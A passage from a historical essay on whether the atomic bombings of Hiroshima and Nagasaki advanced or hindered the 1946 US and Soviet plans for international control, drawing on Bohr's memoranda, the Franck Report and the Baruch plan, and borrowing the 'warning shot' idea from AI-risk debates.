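# Hiroshima as a warning shot: did the destruction make international control of the atomic bomb possible?

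## What were the 1946 control plans, and what does it mean to call Hiroshima a warning shot?

In the 1940s, "international control" meant putting atomic materials, plants and weapons under rules or a body that would bind every nation. The United States and the Soviet Union each brought a plan for it to the United Nations in 1946. The talks had failed by the end of that year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. It is hard to tell whether the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki helped the effort, hurt it or made little difference, partly because so much else happened within weeks of the bombings.

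### The bombings

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki three days later. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August.

Nobody has an exact count of the dead. In *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?* (2020), the historian Alex Wellerstein found that published estimates cluster around two totals. The low total, about 110,000 (70,000 in Hiroshima and 40,000 in Nagasaki), comes from US government and military teams in the 1940s. The high total, about 210,000 (140,000 in Hiroshima and 70,000 in Nagasaki), goes back to a 1977 recount by Japanese and foreign scientists.

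Much of the gap comes from disagreement about who was in the two cities at the time. The American teams worked out, partly from school records, how the death rate fell with distance from the explosion, so their totals depended on how many people they thought had been there. For Nagasaki, the White Sands Missile Range Museum's *Special Mission 16* (2024) lists reports from 1945 and 1946 that put the population before the bombing between 195,000 and 270,000. The 1977 recount added people whom the wartime statistics had missed, such as Korean forced labourers and commuters. The City of Hiroshima now estimates that about 350,000 people were in that city, including soldiers and conscripted labourers, and that roughly 140,000 of them had died by the end of December 1945. Germany's radiation protection office, the BfS, gives ranges of 90,000 to 166,000 early deaths in Hiroshima and 60,000 to 80,000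 in Nagasaki.

Stafford Warren led the casualty survey for the Manhattan Project, the wartime US bomb programme. He told Congress that his team had brought back nothing he could call "more than a guess". The higher total dates from thirty years later, so the people who argued over control in 1946 had the lower figures, if they had any.

### From Bohr to the Soviet test

The idea of international control is older than the bombings. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) begins its history with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who took his worries about an arms race to the British and American leaders in 1944.

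| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1944 | Bohr meets Winston Churchill and suggests telling the Soviet Union about the bomb project and opening talks on control |
| August 1944 | Bohr makes the same case to President Franklin Roosevelt |
| September 1944 | Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who direct US war science, recommend international inspection and a free exchange of scientific information |
| June 1945 | Seven Chicago scientists write the Franck Report on the political effects of the bomb and of how the world first learns of it |
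| July 1945 | The United States tests the first atomic bomb, under the code name Trinity |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 15 November 1945 | The American, British and Canadian leaders call for international control in their Agreed Declaration |
| 27 December 1945 | The Soviet, British and American foreign ministers, meeting in Moscow, propose a UN commission on the subject |
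| 24 January 1946 | The UN General Assembly creates the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) |
| March 1946 | The US State Department receives the Acheson–Lilienthal Report |
| 14 June 1946 | Bernard Baruch presents the American plan to the UNAEC |
| 19 June 1946 | Andrei Gromyko presents the Soviet plan |
| 30 December 1946 | The UNAEC adopts a report built on the American plan by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining |
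| 17 May 1948 | The UNAEC reports that it has reached an impasse |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first bomb and ends the atomic monopoly |

Although the United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb, it had only about half a dozen bombs in mid-1946 and about two dozen by mid-1948, according to *A forerunner of the NPT?* (1986) by Bertrand Goldschmidt, who had been scientific adviser to the French delegation at the UNAEC. (The NPT is the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.) Goldschmidt pointed out that with so few bombs, Washington could not have kept a significant number hidden under a disarmament treaty even if it had wanted to. That stopped being true once the arsenals grew.

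### What the three plans would have done

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report is named after Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state who chaired the supervising committee, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the board of five consultants that wrote it. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer sat on that board with three company executives. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, did not believe that a promise to give up the bomb would hold if nations kept their own plants and merely let inspectors in. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant capable of making bomb material. Nations could still do research and run power stations under licence. This would make cheating easier to spot, because any such plant run by anyone else would be a violation, and inspectors would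 not have to guess what its owner intended. The Authority would spread its plants over many countries so that no one state would be left holding them all if the scheme broke down.

Under the plan, the United States would hand over its knowledge and its plants in stages, ending with how to build the bomb. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan might shorten a well-equipped rival's five-year bomb program by as much as a year. The plan set no date for America to stop making bombs. It also relied on "denatured" fuel that nobody could turn into a weapon. Zaidi and Dafoe note that no such fuel is possible, though people believed in it at the time.

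Baruch, a financier whom President Harry Truman had appointed as delegate to the UNAEC, kept the Authority and added penalties. In his speech, reproduced in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto punishment. Baruch wanted no veto in such cases, arguing that a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only when the control system was working. Zaidi and Dafoe point to two less obvious changes. Baruch left mining and refining to private industry, and he put a survey of raw materials first, so the Soviet Union would have revealed secrets before the United States gave up anything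 comparable. They call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have withdrawn early having given up little.

Gromyko's proposal, five days later, put a ban on the weapons first and left inspection for later study. States would promise never to use atomic bombs, stop making them, and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would then have another three months to pass its own laws against violations. Goldschmidt thought this amounted to one-sided American disarmament, since every government would police itself. That is a fair reading of the draft treaty, but Gromyko also proposed a committee to study how to police production and what sanctions to apply, according to the cable that the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), sent home that evening.

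The two plans put the steps in opposite order. Washington wanted the Soviet Union open to inspectors before it gave up its bombs, and Moscow wanted the bombs gone before it opened up. Goldschmidt traced this to what each side relied on for safety. The United States was cutting its conventional forces and counted on the bomb to hold back the Soviet divisions in Europe. The Soviet Union counted on keeping the locations of its factories and bases secret, so that they would be harder to hit with atomic bombs. Each plan therefore required the other side to give up its main protection first. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, adds that the United States feared that, without solid verification, the Soviet Union could go on building bombs in secret.

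The order of steps seems to have been a deeper disagreement than the veto, since it decided who would be exposed while the plan was being carried out. But the veto mattered to the Soviet Union, which had made it a condition of joining the United Nations. On 19 June Gromyko stressed unanimity without taking up the veto directly, according to the Australian cable, but by December the Soviet objection was explicit. According to a press report that month in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, Soviet delegates were expected to argue again that Baruch's clause violated the Charter. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that the clause was worth the fight, because the only real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty was the threat of war, whatever the voting rules.

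### Warning shot, disclosure and destruction

The sense of "warning shot" used here comes from a much later debate about the dangers of artificial intelligence. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the term to events that could persuade people who are still waiting for evidence of a danger, often by causing harm well short of the worst case. The EA Forum has a narrower definition: a global catastrophe that indirectly reduces existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin) by making people worry more about future catastrophes. By this definition, Hiroshima would count as a warning shot only if the warning had worked, which is the question in dispute.

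A looser definition avoids that by counting as a warning shot any harmful or alarming event, short of the worst case, that could move people to prevent the worst case. Hiroshima fits this definition because the worst case that Barnard and colleagues had in mind was a war in which both sides used atomic bombs on each other's cities, and 1945 fell short of that. But *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* includes the objection that a warning shot, by definition, hurts nobody, and that a shot that hurts someone is just a shot. This objection is plainly right for the people of Hiroshima, since the bombing could be a warning only to everyone else.

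The bombings also combined disclosure with destruction. They showed the world that an atomic bomb existed and worked, and they killed people and ruined two cities. Most people heard of both in the same week, but the United States could have disclosed the bomb without killing anyone. It could have announced the Trinity test in July, or exploded a bomb before witnesses in an uninhabited place, as the Franck Report urged. Any effect that disclosure alone would have had should therefore not be attributed to the destruction.

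Some of the early arguments for control depended only on people knowing that the bomb existed. Barnard and colleagues took their reasons from the Agreed Declaration of November 1945: the bomb was a means of destruction "hitherto unknown", no adequate defence against it existed, and no nation could keep it to itself. The last two follow from the physics and the industry, and would have been just as true if the bomb had only been tested in the desert. In an article of September 1945, reprinted by Chatham House as Wimperis (2025), *The atomic bombing of Japan*, H. E. Wimperis was already calling for a world security organisation to control uranium and the plants that used it. He based his closing argument on ore supplies, detection and human immaturity, and did not mention the dead there. But he was only one British expert, and he may have felt no need to repeat what every reader knew. The horror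 could also have made readers more willing to listen to an argument that never referred to it.

### Three answers

One possible answer is that the destruction enabled control, because seeing what the bomb did to a city led governments to take up a scheme that would otherwise have looked absurd. The best evidence would be people who changed their minds after the reports and photographs came in, and who gave the suffering as their reason. A burst of proposals after August 1945 would be much weaker evidence, because the bomb's existence was disclosed the same day Hiroshima was destroyed, and the war had just ended. Zaidi and Dafoe give four reasons why so radical a plan was considered: fear of atomic war, the memory of the war just over, general enthusiasm for new international bodies, and the scientists' support. Hiroshima bears most directly on the fear, but disclosure alone could have produced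 much of that fear.

The destruction may instead have hardened positions. Soviet leaders may have seen the use of the bomb on cities as a threat, and American leaders may have found the weapon harder to give up after it had succeeded in war. Zaidi and Dafoe report that the use of the bomb sped up the Soviet programme and restarted the British one. This is consistent with hardened positions, but a public test might have had the same effect. Baruch told the UNAEC that a country would want more than words before it gave up any "winning weapons". That phrase is more natural after a victory than after a test, but it is weak evidence by itself. Stronger evidence would be statements by Soviet or American officials that linked a decision to the destruction of the two cities, and not just to the American monopoly on the bomb.

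The destruction may also have changed little. This is more likely if the main ideas for control were on paper before August 1945, and if disputes unrelated to the bombing were enough to make the talks fail. Zaidi and Dafoe lean towards this view of the failure. They call it "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes, and they date the growth of mistrust to early 1945, months before Hiroshima. But the attempt at control and its failure should be judged separately, because the destruction might have helped to get the plans written and played no part in their failure, or it might have won over American scientists while alarming Soviet leaders.

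The most useful evidence comes from people who already knew about the bomb. Scientists and officials inside the Manhattan Project had known of it for years and had seen it work at Trinity. Soviet leaders had their own programme and spies at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapon. The American insiders learned almost nothing new about the bomb itself in August 1945, so if their views on control shifted that month, the most likely causes are the destruction and the end of the war. The Soviet case is harder to interpret, because the bombing also gave Soviet leaders stronger proof of the weapon than their spies' reports had.

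## What did Bohr and the Franck Report expect from a surprise attack with the bomb?

The Franck Report, which seven Chicago scientists wrote before August 1945, predicted that a surprise attack would damage trust in the United States and make international control harder to achieve. In 1944, Niels Bohr wanted to settle when to approach the Soviet Union, and he wrote very little about whether to use the bomb on a city.

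### Bohr's case for an early approach

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned of the Allied bomb project when he reached England. He set out his political case in a memorandum to Roosevelt dated 3 July 1944. *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) includes long passages from it.

Bohr argued that the bomb would change all future warfare, and that without an agreement any temporary advantage might be outweighed by "a perpetual menace to human security". He expected the American and British lead not to last, because the project, though huge, had taken less effort than people had expected, and scientists kept finding easier ways to make the material for the bomb. To stop other countries from competing in secret, every government would have to open its science, its industry and even its military preparations to the rest. Bohr thought no government would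 do this without a guarantee of common security in return.

That argument supports control at some point. Bohr wanted talks to start early because he thought the powers could judge each other's sincerity only once they were discussing what each would concede, so a government that waited for trust before opening talks would never open them. He wanted the side with the lead to begin, and he feared that it would lose the chance if it waited until the war had moved on and the weapon was finished.

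In a second memorandum, of 24 March 1945, Bohr warned that an offer made once preparations for competition were far advanced might look like "an attempt at coercion in which no great nation can be expected to acquiesce". He suggested that governments could begin without giving away any secrets, by asking each other what they would do if the possibilities that physicists everywhere already knew about came true.

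The passages Bohr published do not name the Soviet Union, but J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had listened to him at Los Alamos, was sure that Bohr had it in mind. Oppenheimer described Bohr's thinking in a 1964 lecture, edited by Meade (2023) in *J. Robert Oppenheimer*. By this account, Bohr expected the wartime alliance to break up after the war and knew that the Soviet government would find openness difficult. He wanted the Americans and British to consult it early, as an ally that had suffered invasion and occupation, and to offer full scientific and industrial cooperation. He hoped this might change the whole character of Soviet policy.

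Bohr was hoping for a lot. Oppenheimer admired him, but said that nothing he knew of Stalin's behaviour gave "any shred of hope" that the approach would have worked. Bohr also did not know that Soviet spies had already told Moscow about the project, so an approach in 1944 would have given Stalin less new information than he supposed. But the spying also made secrecy less useful than Churchill thought, and the secrecy gave Stalin proof that his allies were hiding something from him.

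### How far Bohr spoke of using the bomb

In the July 1944 memorandum Bohr set aside the question of "what role it may play in the present war". He added that his initiative could go ahead "without impeding the importance of the project for immediate military objectives", which comes close to assuring the generals that they could continue. Bohr (1944), in *Bohr Letter to Churchill*, raised competition and control but mentioned neither Japan nor the Soviet Union. In March 1945 he assumed that the world would soon learn of the weapon. He hoped people could hear at the same time that the science behind it had helped lay a foundation for peaceful cooperation. He did not discuss whether they would learn of the weapon through a test or an attack.

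Bohr gave a stronger account later, in the 1950 letter, where he recalled urging governments to start cooperating "before there could be any question of use of atomic weapons". Finn Aaserud, director of the Niels Bohr Archive, similarly writes in *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'* that Bohr wanted the Allies to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before they used it, so that they would not destroy Soviet confidence in them at the end of the war.

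Both accounts fit the 1944 memorandum, since an approach made before the weapon is finished also comes before its use. But neither is a prediction about the destruction of a city. If Roosevelt had opened talks with Stalin in 1944 and the United States had still bombed Hiroshima in 1945, it would have done what Bohr asked. What he wrote at the time can fairly count as evidence that he opposed surprise and secrecy towards an ally, but it doesn't show that he opposed the bombing.

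According to *Britain and Hiroshima* (2023), some senior British officials grew anxious about the strategic consequences of using the bomb peremptorily. During 1944 they tried to raise its wartime use and postwar control with Washington as linked questions, but Churchill rebuffed them.

### Churchill, Roosevelt and the Hyde Park agreement

Bohr met Churchill on 16 May 1944. Sir Henry Dale, the president of the Royal Society, had worried that Bohr's "inarticulate whisper" would keep a preoccupied prime minister from understanding him, and he was right. Churchill was busy with the coming Normandy landings and spent much of the meeting discussing other matters with Lord Cherwell, his scientific adviser. In a shorter version of the lecture, for The New York Review of Books, Oppenheimer wrote that Churchill and Cherwell "fell to bickering" and that Bohr could hardly talk. Bohr sent his letter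 six days later to try to make up for the failed meeting. In it he passed on a message that Roosevelt saw both grave dangers and unique opportunities in the project, and hoped to work out with Churchill how to handle them. Oppenheimer knew of no reply.

The meeting with Roosevelt on 26 August went much better. It lasted an hour and a half, according to Bohr's son Aage, whose recollection johnw retells in *the thinkability of nuclear weapons 2b7*, and Roosevelt told Bohr not to let Churchill's reaction discourage him. Bohr followed up on 7 September with a letter, which a Soviet physics journal reprinted in *On the fortieth anniversary of the victory of the Soviet people* (1985). He warned that any leaked news of American progress had probably sped up work elsewhere, and that Germany's atomic expertise would soon be available to all the victors. He also suggested that scientists who had been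 friends before the war could help prepare the ground. Oppenheimer thought this last suggestion might have done harm, presumably because it meant more contact with Soviet physicists.

Later that month the two leaders met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State. In the *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire*, Roosevelt and Churchill (1944) rejected "the suggestion that the world should be informed" about the project with a view to international control. In the same paragraph they agreed that a bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese", and that they would warn Japan that the bombardment would continue until it surrendered. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr to make sure that he leaked nothing to the Russians.

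Few American officials can have known exactly what Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed. After Roosevelt died, they had no authenticated copy of the agreement, so Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had to ask the British for one. The copy Churchill supplied in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)* is dated 18 September, corrected by hand to the 19th.

According to Oppenheimer, Bohr wanted someone with Roosevelt's authority to speak privately to Stalin, and envisaged a public announcement only after the governments had agreed and there was a bomb to announce. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944) records a meeting on 22 September at which Cherwell summarised Bohr's views for Roosevelt. Vannevar Bush came away believing that Bohr favoured immediate disclosure, a threat to use the bomb against Germany, and a peace kept by joint British and American control of the weapon.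 But Bohr's own papers contain none of these proposals, and he had written in his letter of 7 September that the course of the war had probably removed the danger of a German bomb.

Churchill might have liked an accurate summary even less, although Oppenheimer largely blamed the rejection on this confusion. Churchill wanted the closest possible partnership with the United States, and a private approach to Stalin would have conflicted with that. He was alarmed mainly by Bohr's Soviet connection. The physicist Peter Kapitza had written to invite Bohr to Moscow, and although Bohr had cleared his polite refusal with the British secret service, Churchill told Cherwell that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

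The conversation of 22 September briefly turned to the use of the bomb. Bush described the exchange the next day in a note to his colleague James Conant, which Atomic Archive reproduces as *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944). Roosevelt had asked whether the United States should use the bomb against the Japanese or only threaten them with it after a full-scale test at home. Bush thought the question had come up because of Bohr's supposed wish to threaten Germany. He replied that an empty threat would backfire and that they could put off the question for a long time, and Roosevelt agreed. This mistaken report of Bohr's views on Germany is the closest link in the 1944 papers between him and the decision to bomb Japan.

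The bomb already existed when an American president first raised the subject with Stalin. At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, Harry Truman mentioned to him that the United States had a powerful new weapon and was thinking of using it against Japan. According to Oppenheimer, the conversation went no further.

### The Franck Report's argument from trust

Bohr had wanted to approach the Soviet Union before the bomb existed, but by June 1945 it was nearly ready, and the government had to decide how the world would first learn of it. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised Stimson on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), the physicist Arthur Compton told scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory of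 this conclusion, and a group under James Franck then took up the question of how to reveal the bomb.

Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) finished the sixteen-page *Franck Report* on 11 June. Eugene Rabinowitch drafted the text and later credited Franck and Leo Szilard with its emphasis on not using the bomb in Japan.

The Franck Report first considered how the United States might stay safe without an international agreement. The country could try to keep its methods secret, but Russian scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and could retrace the American steps within a few years. It could try to corner the world's uranium, but the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and was unlikely to have none. It could build more and bigger bombs than anyone else, but a rival that feared being outgunned would be more tempted to strike first, perhaps with bombs hidden in American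 cities beforehand. The only protection left was to disperse the country's industry and city populations, which the report recognized would be difficult.

The Franck Report argued that atomic war would be abhorrent to every government, even the Soviet one, which had the space to survive an attack but would still "shudder" at the loss of Moscow and Leningrad. All the powers should therefore want an agreement, and "only lack of mutual trust, and not lack of desire for agreement" could prevent one.

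If lack of trust is the obstacle to international control, the first use of the bomb matters for what it shows other countries about the United States. Franck and colleagues thought that after a surprise attack on Japan, the United States would find it very hard to persuade anyone that it sincerely wanted the bomb abolished. It would have secretly prepared and suddenly released a weapon "as indiscriminate as the rocket bomb" and vastly more destructive. They expected the attack to deeply shock Russia, as well as friendly and neutral countries. They were also unsure that the American public would approve, since recent polls had found it opposed to using poison gas even to shorten the war with Japan.

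The premise about trust is the weakest part of the argument. A government can dread atomic war and still decide that its best protection is a bomb of its own. It can also want an agreement in principle but reject any terms that would leave it exposed while the agreement takes effect, which is roughly what both sides did in 1946. If that also counts as a lack of trust, the term covers nearly every reason for refusing, and it is less clear that a gentler introduction of the bomb would have removed those reasons.

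Franck and colleagues wrote that no nation could stake its existence on other nations' signatures, and they sketched two kinds of control. An international board could ration uranium ore through agents stationed at the mines, which would also rule out atomic power stations. Or it could allow unlimited production and keep account of every pound of uranium. Either system would let governments rely less on each other's word, but they would still need some trust to let the agents in, so the argument still holds in a weaker form.

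The passage attributes the expected harm to the secrecy, the suddenness and the indiscriminate killing together. Of these, only the killing concerns the destruction rather than the disclosure of the bomb. Announcing the weapon in advance would have removed the suddenness, but no choice made in June 1945 could undo three years of secrecy towards an ally.

### A demonstration before United Nations witnesses

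The Franck Report proposed exploding a bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of all the United Nations, instead of making a surprise attack. "United Nations" still meant the wartime alliance, whose members were then founding the organisation. After the demonstration, America could tell the world, "You see what weapon we had but did not use." It would also offer to give up using the bomb in future and to work out with other nations how to supervise it.

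The Franck Report left open the possibility of bombing Japan after a demonstration, if the United Nations and the American public approved, and perhaps after calling on Japan to surrender or at least to evacuate a certain region. Other nations would then share the responsibility. The report opposed an unannounced attack that the United States had decided on alone.

A demonstration might not have built trust. In his March memorandum, Bohr warned that an approach made late, with the weapons far along, could look like coercion. Showing rivals a new bomb before asking them to negotiate invites the same suspicion, and Franck and colleagues themselves wrote of wanting to "capitalize fully on the advantage which its possession gives us". Watching an explosion in a desert would still probably have alarmed the Soviet representatives less than hearing of a destroyed city. But the demonstration was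 a substitute for the early, private talks that Bohr had wanted, and the Chicago group did not propose holding such talks first.

### If control was possible, and if it was not

The Franck Report did not claim to know whether international control could be achieved, so it argued from both possibilities. On the "optimistic" view that an agreement was possible, a surprise attack might not be worth it even if it saved American lives, because the loss of trust could destroy the chance of an agreement. On the "pessimistic" view, an agreement was out of reach and an arms race would follow, so the United States should want the race to begin as late as possible. Either an attack or a demonstration would speed up other countries' work by proving that the bomb worked. If the United States kept the bomb secret, they would enter the race "only reluctantly, on the basis of guesswork".

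Franck and colleagues wanted to delay the arms race at least until the United States had a "really substantial stockpile", which they thought would take another five or six years. It had taken about three years to learn to make bomb material by separating the rare isotope of uranium or producing an equivalent. They expected the stockpile to come from the next stage, turning ordinary uranium and thorium into bomb material.

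| What the United States does | If control is possible | If control is not possible |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs Japan without warning | Loses trust and may lose the agreement | Starts the arms race early |
| Shows the bomb to United Nations witnesses | Gets the best conditions for an agreement | Starts the arms race early |
| Keeps the bomb secret | May arouse distrust as others learn of the work | Lengthens its lead, if money continues and little leaks |

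The argument against a surprise attack is strong because the attack does badly whether or not international control is possible, so one can oppose it without settling that question first. Choosing an alternative is harder. The demonstration is the best option if control is possible and a mistake if it is not, so anyone recommending it has to say how likely control is. Franck and colleagues gave no estimate. They called control a difficult problem but thought it soluble, and they left the country's highest leaders to weigh the options.

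The Franck Report acknowledged in its summary that keeping the bomb secret had problems too. Without a demonstration, the public might not pay for further work, and enough information might leak to start the race anyway. Other nations might also come to distrust a country that went on developing such a weapon in secret, which would make an eventual agreement harder. Hiding the bomb could therefore damage trust, as using it could. The leaks were also worse than the report's writers knew. The Soviet government had spies at Los Alamos and did not have to guess, so silence would have gained the United States less time than the pessimistic argument assumed.

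The comparison also depends on how much the attack would do to end the war. Franck and colleagues doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will or ability to resist, since ordinary bombing would already have burned most of its big cities. Someone who expected the bombs to end the war in days and so save a great many lives could accept all of the report's claims about trust and still favour the attack.

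### The forecasts

The Franck Report predicted that without an effective agreement, a serious arms race would be under way by "the morning after our first demonstration" that such weapons existed. Other nations might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten years to catch up with the United States if it kept working hard on the weapons.

The Soviet test of August 1949 came four years after Hiroshima, at the far end of the Franck Report's shorter range. The forecast was good, but its accuracy is not evidence that the attack itself caused the arms race. The report used "demonstration" to mean any event that revealed the bomb's existence, so the same forecast would have applied after an explosion on an empty island. To test what the report predicted about the destruction, one has to examine whether other governments trusted the United States less because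 of what it did to the two cities.

The Franck Report was less accurate about the weapon itself. In June, it expected that in ten years a bomb would equal 20,000 tons of TNT and could destroy about three square miles of a city. The bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki two months later was already about that powerful. The report also expected bombs within ten years that could each destroy more than ten square miles. By its calculation, a country with ten tons of atomic explosives could then wreck 500 square miles or more in a surprise attack, which is why it advised scattering the cities.

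### The original and the published text

Rabinowitch asked the government to declassify the report in January 1946. An officer who passed on the request thought the scientists wanted to show that they had foreseen the political problems before the bombs fell. In February the Manhattan Project gave Rabinowitch eight changes to make, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed a censored text in May. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, identified what had been removed.

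Some of the cuts had a plausible security reason. The censor removed mentions of thorium, which the head of the Manhattan Project was secretly trying to buy up around the world. He also changed "million" to "thousand" in a phrase about how many times more destructive the bomb was than the rocket bomb. Wellerstein thinks the larger number probably came too close to hinting at a hydrogen bomb.

Other cuts were purely political. The censor struck out the statement that how the bomb was first revealed was of "great, perhaps fateful importance", and the warning that a surprise attack "may easily destroy all our chances of success". He removed the closing appeal to treat the bomb as a matter of long-range policy aimed at international control. He also replaced the scientists' statement that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone" with a milder phrase about military tactics.

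One sentence of the Franck Report was so heavily inked and typed over that Wellerstein could not read it until he found an original copy in the US National Archives in 2014. In his reading, Franck and his colleagues feared that early, unannounced use of the bomb might lead other nations to see the United States "as a nascent Germany", though he is unsure of one word, "nascent". The sentence contained no secrets, and it is the report's bluntest statement of how the attack might look from abroad.

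Readers in May 1946 could still follow the argument about trust. FAS's *The "Franck Report"* (1945), the text that the Federation of American Scientists keeps online, includes the passage on how hard it would be to persuade the world of America's good faith, but lacks the sentence that drew the conclusion for international control. The censor removed that sentence while Dean Acheson's committee was working on the American plan, so the public debated that plan without the scientists' plainest warning.

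The two texts differ in other ways that the censor's list does not explain. In the June text, Russia and the neutral countries "will be deeply shocked", and in the edited one they "may be". The edited text also omits the doubt about whether the first bombs would defeat Japan, places the 20,000-ton bomb in the present instead of ten years ahead, and gives the area of the United States as three million square miles, which is more accurate than the original six million.

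Wellerstein could not tell who made some of these changes. The scientists probably softened at least some of the wording, because the passage he quotes with "million" still in place already has "may" where the June text has "will".

The edit also changed what America would say after the demonstration. In the June text, America is simply ready to renounce the bomb's use and to join other nations in working out supervision. In the edited text, it will renounce the bomb "if other nations join us in this renunciation" and agree to an efficient system of control. The change is small, but it bears on who should give something up first, a question on which the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed in 1946.

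The edited text also moves the doubts about secrecy from the summary into the main argument and sharpens them. It argues that other nations may already know something of the American work, so putting off a demonstration may not prevent a race and "may only create additional mistrust". The June summary shows that the scientists had seen this problem before Hiroshima, though someone comparing only the main arguments might think the concession was added afterwards.

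### What happened to the report in Washington

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. One of Stimson's aides told him, falsely, that the secretary was out of town, and he left the report with an assistant. Nobody knows whether Stimson read it. Four days later, a panel of four scientists advising the Interim Committee, including Oppenheimer, reported that it saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. Rabinowitch remembered feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall".

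Compton, who also sat on that panel, had complained in a covering note that Franck's group had not considered how many lives the bomb would probably save. That was a little unfair, since they had mentioned American lives and argued that the loss of confidence might outweigh them, though they had not tried to estimate the number. He also challenged their central argument, writing that if the United States did not use the bomb in this war, the world would have "no adequate warning" of what to expect in the next one.

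## Why did other scientists think that use on a city would help?

Compton's point about an adequate warning is a warning-shot argument. He made it on 12 June 1945, eight weeks before Hiroshima, in his covering note to the report by Franck and colleagues. A few other people who favoured using the bomb wrote similar things before August, but they wrote briefly and usually gave the warning as one reason among several, so it is easy to read too much into their words.

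### Making the first use "spectacular"

The officers and scientists who picked the targets had already thought about how the attack would look from abroad. The Target Committee (1945) met on 10 and 11 May in Oppenheimer's office at Los Alamos, and those present included the mathematician John von Neumann and the British physicist William Penney. Its members agreed on two psychological aims: to have the greatest possible effect on Japan, and to make the attack "sufficiently spectacular for the importance of the weapon to be internationally recognized" once the news came out.

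They compared targets by this standard. They thought the people of Kyoto were "more highly intelligent" and so better able to appreciate what the weapon meant. Hiroshima was small enough for one bomb to destroy much of it, and the nearby hills might focus the blast. The emperor's palace in Tokyo was the most famous target but had the least strategic value. Stimson later took Kyoto off the list because of its history and culture.

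The members could not be sure of a spectacular result. They planned for the uranium bomb to explode with the force of 5,000 or 15,000 tons of ordinary explosive, and for the plutonium bomb they allowed for as little as 700 tons. They looked for important targets in urban areas more than three miles across that bombers were unlikely to have attacked by August. They wanted any small military target to lie inside a much larger area that the blast could damage, in case the bomb missed, and this was part of the reason for aiming at a city.

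The minutes do not explain why the members wanted international recognition. They may have hoped to persuade other governments to control the bomb, or to frighten them. *The Interim Committee* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2014) takes the second view, treating recognition as a way to show the Soviet Union American military power. This is plausible. In his diary for 15 May, a few days after the meeting, Stimson called the bomb the "master card" of American diplomacy (cited in Burr, 2005, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*). The minutes are good evidence that the planners wanted the world to take notice, but since they mention neither the Soviet Union nor control, they reveal little about the response the planners wanted.

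### The Scientific Panel's paper

On 31 May the physicist Ernest Lawrence suggested to the Interim Committee that a demonstration might convince Japan to surrender. Those present discussed the idea over lunch and rejected it, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb programme. They worried that the bomb might fail, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that the weapon would lose its shock value. The worries about the plane and the prisoners apply only to a demonstration in Japan, not to one on a barren island in front of allied witnesses, which the Franck Report proposed eleven days later.

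Lawrence, Compton, Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi made up the Scientific Panel that advised the committee. Stimson's office asked for their view of the first use, and they answered on 16 June in a paper of less than two pages, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). They wanted the first use to "promote a satisfactory adjustment of our international relations", and they also recognised a duty to save American lives.

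The panel reported that its fellow scientists disagreed with one another. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration, because they hoped to outlaw atomic weapons and feared that using them now would weaken America's position in later negotiations. Others stressed the chance to save American lives and believed that immediate military use "will improve the international prospects". The panel felt closer to those who favoured military use.

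The only explanation in the paper is that these scientists cared more about preventing war than about getting rid of "this specific weapon". That does not explain how bombing a city would help prevent war. They may have shared Compton's idea of a warning. They may also have thought that a quick victory or a visible American advantage would make peace more stable. The paper is therefore weaker evidence for the warning-shot argument than it first appears.

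It also fails to answer the Franck Report. *Why the United States Did Not Demonstrate the Bomb's Power* (Yoshida and von Hippel, 2016) points out that the panel considered a different audience. Franck's group wanted to show the bomb to the allies to prepare for an agreement after the war. The panel replied that it could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war", which is a judgement about Japan. A demonstration that failed to end the war could still have kept the allies' trust. The panel could fairly have answered that people would go on dying in the meantime, but it did not weigh those deaths against the allies' trust.

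Even the judgement about Japan was based on little work. In *Martian perspectives*, Wellerstein (2012) writes that the project's scientists spent a huge amount of time making the bombs deadlier and no technical effort on how the bombs might end the war without bloodshed. The panel claimed no "special competence" in the political, social and military problems that the bomb raised.

### The advice to tell the allies first

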